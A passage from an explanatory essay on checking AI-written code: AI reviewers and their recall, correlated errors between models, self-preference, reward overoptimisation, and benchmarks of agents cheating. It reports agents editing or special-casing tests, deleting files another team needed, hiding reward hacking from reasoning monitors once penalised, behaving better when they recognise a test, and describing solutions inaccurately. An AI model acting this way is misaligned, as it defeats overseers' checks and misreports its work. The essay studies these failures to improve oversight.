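A port like Bun's could in principle avoid most of this work by using the old program as the specification. The proof would have to show that the old and new versions always behave alike. Such a proof would have caught all 19 known regressions, but it would also have required the new version to keep the old one's bugs. It would also need precise descriptions of both programming languages, which other projects could reuse.

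Much other work has no formal specification. A shop that asks an agent to redesign its website could prove that the checkout charges the right price and never shows one customer another's invoice. But it would still have to watch some customers use the site to find out whether they can tell where to click.

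## Do AI reviewers miss the errors that AI authors make?

An AI reviewer can work from the same plain-language request that the author received, so teams can use it on work that lacks the formal specification needed for a proof. But its verdict is a judgement rather than a proof, and if the author is also an AI model, both may misread the request in the same way.

Suppose an agent adds the invoice page to the shop's website, and a second model reviews the change. The review might go like this:

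1. The reviewer reads the request and the *diff*, the list of lines that the agent added, changed or removed. The new page looks up an invoice by its number, and nothing in the diff checks who is asking.
2. It explores the repository, which holds the rest of the project's code. The existing order page compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer, so the invoice page probably should too.
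3. It runs the program to test this suspicion. It creates two customers, logs in as one, and asks for the other's invoice. The page displays it.
4. It writes a comment that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it.

A static analyser would have missed this flaw, and the AI reviewer could have missed it too if it hadn't checked the order page.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) was an early AI reviewer that read code but didn't explore or run it. Given a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, it wrote comments on the answer. To produce training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code, described it, and rated several critiques of the altered code. They tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that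 the contractors would rate highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. Those bugs were typically harder for people to spot than ChatGPT's natural errors, so this result doesn't show how CriticGPT and the contractors would compare on ordinary work. On ChatGPT's natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

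### What is a review comment worth?

By late 2025 OpenAI had trained a reviewer that can explore a repository and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how it works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They wanted it to make only comments that are worth a developer's time, which they express as a formula:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

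Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. A comment with a 60% chance of being right then saves an average of 36 − 10 − 2 = 24 minutes. A comment with less than a 23% chance wastes more time than it saves. If checking a comment takes 40 minutes because the code is part of a large system, the threshold rises to 69%. Unless uncaught bugs in large systems also waste more time, the reviewer should then withhold more comments, which lowers its recall.

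OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision in its code reviewer, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it explore the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved the results further.

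The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. A comment that leads to a change was probably useful, so these figures are some evidence of the reviewer's precision, but they don't measure how many bugs it missed.

Trębacz and colleagues measured a new reviewer's recall, the share of known problems it found, while varying how much computing it could use. An earlier review model had raised these problems, and people had confirmed them. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, which supports the idea that finding a mistake can take much less work than avoiding one. But recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code, and fell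 faster as the computing budget shrank.

The test set contained only errors that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had then identified, so it left out any that AI reviewers tend to overlook. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so the main worry is errors that both miss, which this test couldn't reveal. OpenAI concludes from the comment figures that oversight isn't being meaningfully weakened, but acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure this.

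### How many bugs do reviewers catch?

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in *CRBugBench*, a set of 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, with at least one known bug in each change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, counted a bug as caught if it was among the reviewer's top five findings. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the change was merged, and Opus 5 caught 79.6% of these. It caught 64.2% of the other half, which people discovered only after the merge. An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes, while a human review would cost $50 on Haynes's assumptions.

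Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had caught 47.7%, and models newer than Opus 5 may do better still. But several results are discouraging for long tasks. The odds of catching a bug fell by 41% for each standard-deviation increase in the size of the code change, measured on a logarithmic scale. One such increase would lower a 70% chance of catching a bug to 58%. Reviewers also did worse when a change mixed source code with tests and configuration files.

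Their performance dropped again, by up to 25.5%, on 800 changes from two very large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these changes were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Most of the bugs the reviewers missed were in files they had opened. Across six leading models, 95.6% of the reviews opened the faulty file, but only 56.2% identified the bug.

These bugs came from changes made between 2015 and 2026, so people probably wrote most of the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that tested reviewers on 90 patches coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a manual recheck showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch. They could run code but couldn't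 see the stricter tests.

At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. The much smaller Haiku 5.5 accepted 51% of the wrong patches, but each review cost less than a cent, against 12 cents for Opus. Among all the agents' Django patches that passed the tests, one in six was wrong. At that rate, 91% of the patches that Opus accepts would be right, compared with 83% without a review. The review would therefore remove about half the errors that the tests let through.

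For 32 of the 55 accepted patches, the original request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so some of them may not have been wrong in any way that matters. The first author runs Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs AI reviews before every code submission, so the company has little reason to exaggerate the reviewers' failures.

Two benchmarks with older models found lower recall. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best reviewers detected about a third of known bugs in 174 changes to Python projects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, detected only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how often its comments were useful would have greatly overestimated how many bugs it caught.

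In Kumar's *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight models found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers raised, and adding more of the surrounding code to the prompt made their results worse. This seems to contradict OpenAI's experience with repository access. The results probably differ because OpenAI's reviewer chose what to read, while Kumar's models received a fixed selection. Human comments are also an unreliable standard, since reviewers miss real bugs and often comment on matters of taste.

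### Checking how the agent worked

A reviewer can also examine the record of what an agent did. Suppose someone asks an agent to track their February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has finished. The report gives $1,147 as the total spent at Amazon, but the account data the agent retrieved adds up to $1,832.48. A reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the report with the agent's records.

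Sauron, a system from the data company Scale AI, automates such comparisons. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. First, a model searches the results and the record for evidence about each criterion in a list. Second, a separate check compares each claim with its source. If that requires interpretation, a model sees only the claim and the cited passage. Third, a verdict counts only if the confirmed claims support it.

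Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant runs by Claude Opus 4.8, with 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol, found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it flagged as unmet were in fact unmet. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96, against 0.92 for the best competing system. It cost $2.98 per run, 23% less than that competitor. In a separate test with planted faults, including simulated reward hacking, Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs.

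Most of these runs were short, with a median of 20 tool calls, and each came with an average of 26 criteria. Somebody has to supply such a list for a new task. Sauron did worse at finding real errors in records of coding work. It located 43% of them and got both the place and type right for only 10%, though it still did better than its competitors. Across the benchmark that included those records, Sauron cost about twice as much as the alternatives, because ruling out a type of error can require reading the whole record. That cost is likely to grow with the length of the task.

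### Two reviewers can share a blind spot

One AI reviewer that misses a quarter or half of the bugs isn't enough to make a long task safe, and adding a second helps less if the two tend to miss the same bugs. Let q be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, their misses are independent, and if r is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is:

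q² + r · q · (1 − q)

The table applies this to two reviewers that each miss 10% of errors, using the earlier example of a 40-hour task with 20 errors.

| Correlation r | Missed by both | Expected survivors out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches slightly less than half of the errors the first one missed, instead of nine tenths. Making both reviewers more accurate doesn't solve this, because at that correlation the second reviewer still misses at least half of the errors the first one missed, however small q becomes.

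The same formula applies to an author and a reviewer. Suppose an author gets 10% of the yes-or-no decisions in a task wrong, and the reviewer would also get 10% wrong if it made them itself. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the reviewer repeats 55% of the author's mistakes and catches the other 45%. Errors that an author hides deliberately are harder to catch than accidental ones, because the author can choose errors that the reviewer is likely to miss.

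Running the same reviewer twice may add almost nothing. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review 20 of the patches again at high effort, and it gave the same verdict every time. Yang and colleagues pooled reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol. A single review caught 57% of the bugs on average, and three pooled reviews caught 61%, at about 3.6 times the cost. If the reviews' misses had been independent, three reviews would have caught about 92%. The step that merged the findings may have discarded some correct ones, so the reviews may have differed more than the 61% suggests.

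### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program independently, and a voter picks the majority output. This could also solve the shop's oracle problem. Without an old pricing program as a reference, the shop could have two models write the function, run both versions on a million orders, and check only the orders where the outputs differ. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the method used to be very expensive, and that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

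The method works only if independently written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

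Six of the 27 versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs, eight versions failed together. If failures were independent, this would happen in fewer than one in 5,000 experiments of this size, even if every version failed 1% of the time. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

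Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misrepresenting it. Independent versions are still useful despite this result, because comparing them exposes every error that only one of them makes. But if both of the shop's models make the same mistake about orders of exactly €100, the two functions agree on all million orders and both overcharge.

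### Language models often choose the same wrong answer

Language models have a lot in common because companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

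More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company also agreed more, but this added only about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. The 60% means that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks, but it isn't a value for r, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often both are wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another, the grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

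Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just because both are usually right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

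Newer studies find similar patterns in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. Neither study involved code, which can be tested by running it, so r could be quite different for code reviewers.

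A human and an AI reviewer seem less likely to miss the same bugs than two AI reviewers are. In the sample that Yang and colleagues used, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge. People and Opus 5 together caught 82.1%, close to the 86% expected if their misses were independent. The sample contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so the combined rate may be overstated. Even so, adding a human reviewer to an AI reviewer looks more useful than adding a second AI, though it takes more human time.

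### Do models favour their own work?

A model that reviews its own code might also judge it too leniently. This *self-preference* differs from a shared blind spot because the reviewer could recognise the same error in someone else's work. The evidence for it is mixed, partly because a model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), summarising earlier work, points out that simple comparisons can confuse bias with real differences in quality.

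*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favor their own answers. When a judge can't solve a problem, it may accept any model's wrong answer, and its own wrong answers tend to be on such problems. It can therefore appear to favor itself when it doesn't. Controlling for this removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results that had shown self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

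*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges worked from explicit criteria, including on a coding benchmark, where it was stronger if the judge recognised the work as its own. Studies disagree about whether hiding the author's name removes this bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had done the work. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias on medical questions.

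Models can find many of their own errors when told to look. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models checked 89 pieces of their own code for vulnerabilities. An automatic solver had proved all 89 vulnerable, and the models flagged 70 and missed 19 (21%). However, the test included no safe code, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### A different model

If a model tends to miss its own errors, a model from another company should make a better reviewer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run through Codex). One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a reviewer that couldn't run code then submitted each solution unchanged or corrected. The table gives the share of solutions that passed hidden tests.

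| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 more than GPT-5.5's own review did. But GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse, breaking 13 correct solutions and fixing 3 incorrect ones. The reviewer's ability seems to matter more than whether it differs from the author. Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude's help, at about half the cost, so for these problems the stronger model was best used to write the code.

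Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a clear gain. But that wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 would find, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer. A cheaper model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

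Yang and colleagues pooled reviews from three models with similar recall, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Together, the three reviews caught 60% of the bugs, slightly fewer than three reviews by one model did. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised its recall by 5.3 points, more than either combination did, at about the same cost.

### Different information

Reviewers can also differ in what they see. In Yang and colleagues' study, every model approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a browser-testing tool, because a comment in the code and the author's description both said what it was supposed to do. A reviewer that saw only the original request and the code, without the author's explanations, couldn't have made this mistake for the same reason. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on test writing, models wrote better tests when they hadn't seen the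 faulty code.

Limiting what reviewers see has brought only small gains so far. Song found that Claude reviewed work only slightly better in a fresh session, where it couldn't see the conversation that had produced the work, than in the same conversation, and the difference could be due to chance. Withholding the original requirements helped two weaker reviewers a little and made no difference to the strongest. In Sauron, removing the model that sees only a claim and its source lowered the F1 score by 0.03 and cut the cost by a third.

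Another approach is to write the same specification in two formal languages and compare the results, which can reveal an error if the two versions are wrong in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined pairs of AI-written specifications in which both were wrong. On one benchmark, 25.2% of same-language pairs were wrong in the same way, compared with 21.9% of pairs in different languages. On a harder benchmark, the shares were 10.1% and 5.7%.

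### Evidence from running the code

The most convincing remedy for false alarms is to make the reviewer demonstrate the problem. A failing test, or one customer's invoice appearing on another customer's screen, is persuasive whichever model found it. A person can also check it quickly, which lowers the cost of human verification in OpenAI's formula. Running a test also leaves the reviewer with less need to guess. GPT-5.5 had to judge Claude's solutions without running them, and it broke 13 that worked.

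Misses are harder to reduce this way, because a reviewer has to identify a possible problem before it can design a test for it. Shen's reviewers could run anything and still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Existing reviewers also seldom run code. In Yang and colleagues' study, they did so in only 8% of their turns and spent about three quarters of them reading and searching. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than the other models, and this occasionally helped. When reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a video downloader, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code, and found that it worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

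## What is a check worth once models are trained to pass it?

A test suite or AI reviewer that misses few errors in one model's code may miss many in another's. This is especially likely if a developer has trained the second model to pass similar checks, because that training rewards any code that passes, including code with errors the checks miss.

### Training on automatic rewards

Developers train coding models partly by *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. For code, the score often comes from a test suite and may be just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

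Suppose a company trains a model to write the shop's pricing function and scores it with the two tests for €50 and €200. In 40 of 100 attempts, the model calculates the discount correctly, and in two it just returns the two expected answers. All 42 attempts earn the same reward, so training reinforces both behaviors, but mostly the correct calculation. On a much harder task, the model might find a correct solution once in 100 attempts and exploit a gap in the tests four times, so four fifths of the reward would go to reward hacking. Long tasks tend to be harder, so training on them could teach more reward hacking than training on short ones, unless their tests have fewer gaps.

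### How much a pass proves

Suppose half of the work that agents submit is good, and a checker passes 95% of good work and 10% of bad work. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a piece of work is good once it has passed:

P(good | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

If training raises the pass rate of bad work to 60% and changes nothing else, the probability that accepted work is good drops to 0.61. Out of 100 pieces of work, the checker now accepts 30 bad ones instead of 5. A manager who watches only the overall pass rate sees it rise from about 53% to 78%, although the work is no better.

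In practice, training also makes models better at the task. If 86% of all submitted work were good, a pass would again mean a 90% chance of good work, even with the new pass rates. But the check would then raise the team's confidence only from 86% to 90%, whereas it used to raise it from 50% to 90%. Most of the assurance would come from the model's track record, which somebody has to establish by other means.

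### Pushing a score too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured a similar effect before AI agents could work on long tasks. They optimised language models against a *reward model*, a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human opinions would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences and used those models' scores to train the language models. At first the gold score rose along with the training score, but beyond some point it stalled or fell with further training. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*.

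For reinforcement learning, the curve is:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d measures how far training has moved the model's answers from where they started. Specifically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

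*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of training depends on the data behind the reward model. If M is the number of comparisons it learned from and K is d², the gain that training can achieve grows roughly as:

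√( min( log M, K ) )

In tests with a large gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of comparisons, increasing them from a thousand to a million only about doubles the K that the reward model can support and raises the achievable gain by roughly 40%. A company that uses an AI reviewer as its reward would therefore need far more human judgements for each further improvement. The experiments used learned judges of chat answers, so the formula may not apply to test suites.

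### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models exploit tests. It uses two coding benchmarks whose tests were changed to contradict the instructions, for example by altering one expected output. Models were told to follow the instructions over the tests and not to modify the tests. A model can pass only by breaking these rules, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

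When one expected output in the tests was altered, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, but on only 2.9% of the short problems from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These rates don't measure how often models cheat when they could succeed honestly. But agents do encounter impossible tests in ordinary use. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, it found that more than a quarter of it was broken, in some cases because the instructions pointed towards behaviour that the tests rejected.

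### Cheating on long tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers evaluation tasks that take people over eight hours to complete. It found that the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way in at least 16% of the runs that seemed to succeed. Before review, a pass on one of these tasks therefore had at most an 84% chance of being a real success.

Cheating is also the reason why METR has no robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Its estimates of the 50% horizon depend on what happens to those runs:

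| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating doesn't help much either, because it removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

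Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, studied even longer tasks, which they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One of the 20 tasks is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software on many computers, in another programming language. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent appeared to try to cheat, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a deliberate way around the checks. The rate of such submissions was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

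None of the 132 submissions of this kind earned any credit. By the same calculation as for random tests, zero in 132 suggests that fewer than about 2.3% of such attempts would succeed. However, an AI judge identified the cheating from the run records, and it would have counted a method that left no trace as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

### When the task grows and the tests don't

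An agent can also fit its work to the tests without any deliberate trick. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. In each task, the agent saw tests that cover one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features as real users would, but add no new requirements. For a database, the agent might see one test for joining tables and another for grouping rows, while a held-out test does both in one query.

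Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-out ones. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. For tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so some long tasks had small gaps.

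Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. In one case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored answers. But much of the gap came from features that worked separately and failed when combined, which could simply be poor engineering. A team that relied on the visible tests would be misled either way.

The benchmark also barely increases the number of visible tests as the tasks grow. The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so the long tasks have about a ninth as many tests per line. The growing gap may be due as much to having fewer tests per line as to the length of the tasks. A test suite that grew with the program would probably do better, at a higher cost.

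### Do the newest models cheat less?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Results from December look much better for some companies. The security firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in which an agent could take a shortcut, such as freeing up disk space by deleting a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the shortcut in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9%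 for Grok 4.7.

Low cheating rates may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Across a wider set of test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated only about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, and the post concludes that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Its low average may therefore come mainly from environments that it can recognise as traps. The post calls all of this very tentative. In some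 runs that first looked honest, the numbers in the model's description of its solution differed from those in its code, which could mislead a reviewer who relies on the description.

### Penalties can hide cheating

One remedy is to have a monitor look for cheating during training and penalise the model whenever it finds some. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, often mentioning the cheating openly, so a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch a lot. But the penalty can also train the model to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning.

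Google saw this happen in a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

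If a monitor read only the reasoning and caught every hack mentioned there, its recall would have dropped from about 89% to 64%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the hacking was going away.

After seeing OpenAI's o3 cheat in 2025, METR warned in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it encourages subtler cheating. It recommended using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and fixing those flaws instead. METR also writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

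### What it costs to catch

Checking for cheating is one reason a horizon estimate takes METR at least one to two weeks. Language models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacks, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

People have to be involved because automatic flagging raises too many false alarms and misses too much cheating. In its work on o3, METR found that its methods had a very high false-alarm rate. Telling a clever solution from a cheat can also require careful reading and familiarity with the task. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

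Longer runs also take longer to read. The agents in *SWE-Marathon* wrote an average of about 148,000 tokens per run, or roughly 110,000 words, excluding tool output. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than seven hours to read one run and about five working years to read all 1,300. Desai and colleagues therefore used an AI judge, which cannot detect anything that the record doesn't show.

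### Checks the model hasn't seen

Hiding the tests works well against most kinds of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell to almost zero. But the models also did worse on the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating, because they could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the original tasks. It also stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, but not from writing code that treats the tests as special cases.

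Most *SWE-Marathon* tasks therefore have two sets of checks, one that the agent can use while working and a stricter hidden one for the final score. *SpecBench* does the same, with an average of 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per task. Held-out tests can more than double the number of tests somebody has to produce.

A held-out check loses value when agents can keep trying. Suppose it passes 10% of bad work, and an agent whose work fails submits another bad version with a different mistake. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Ten attempts without any training therefore raise the pass rate about as much as training did in the earlier example, where it reached 60%. Feedback can make this worse. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions and giving details of the failed tests raised the average cheating rate from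 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on honest tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

A team can limit the number of attempts, or replace the held-out tests after using them. Replacing them takes little work when an oracle can supply new answers. For a port like Bun's, the team could run the old program on new inputs every time. Property-based tests already generate new random inputs on each run, so an agent can't memorise them, though it can still exploit a rule that is too weak. If people have to work out the expected results by hand, each replacement takes as much work as writing the original tests. There is little direct evidence on how much replacing tests reduces cheating.

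### Better training environments

Repairing a scoring program removes the reward for a particular cheat, so training no longer teaches the model to use it or hide it. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues have an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, then fix whatever it finds. They also run a few trial attempts and read the logs. This takes a lot of work per task, but the repaired task can then be used for any number of runs. Desai and colleagues cite a finding that agents can exploit the checks in more than 15% of the tasks in five major agent benchmarks.

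A flawed environment may also cause harm beyond the task. According to InternetUA, an August 2026 Anthropic study found that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Letting models stop and ask a person for help with a faulty task can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave models this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Somebody then has to answer the requests, but a clear report of a broken test takes less time to deal with than a hidden cheat.

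Stricter instructions are even easier to add, but much less dependable. They cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. METR similarly found that o3 still planned to cheat in most runs of one task after being told not to.

The differences between models are the best evidence that training can reduce cheating. On the same *SWE-Marathon* tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted a way around the checks about 50 times as often as Opus 4.7. Both are advanced models, so capable agents don't have to cheat often, but the published rates don't show which part of Anthropic's training made Opus 4.7 cheat less.

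## Can a long task be split into steps that are cheap to check?

Tests and AI reviewers both tend to miss more as the work gets larger. Splitting a long task might avoid this. If a 40-hour task consists of 40 one-hour steps, and a checker can judge each step without looking at the others, checking the whole task takes 40 times as much effort as checking a one-hour task, so checking stays a flat share of the total work.

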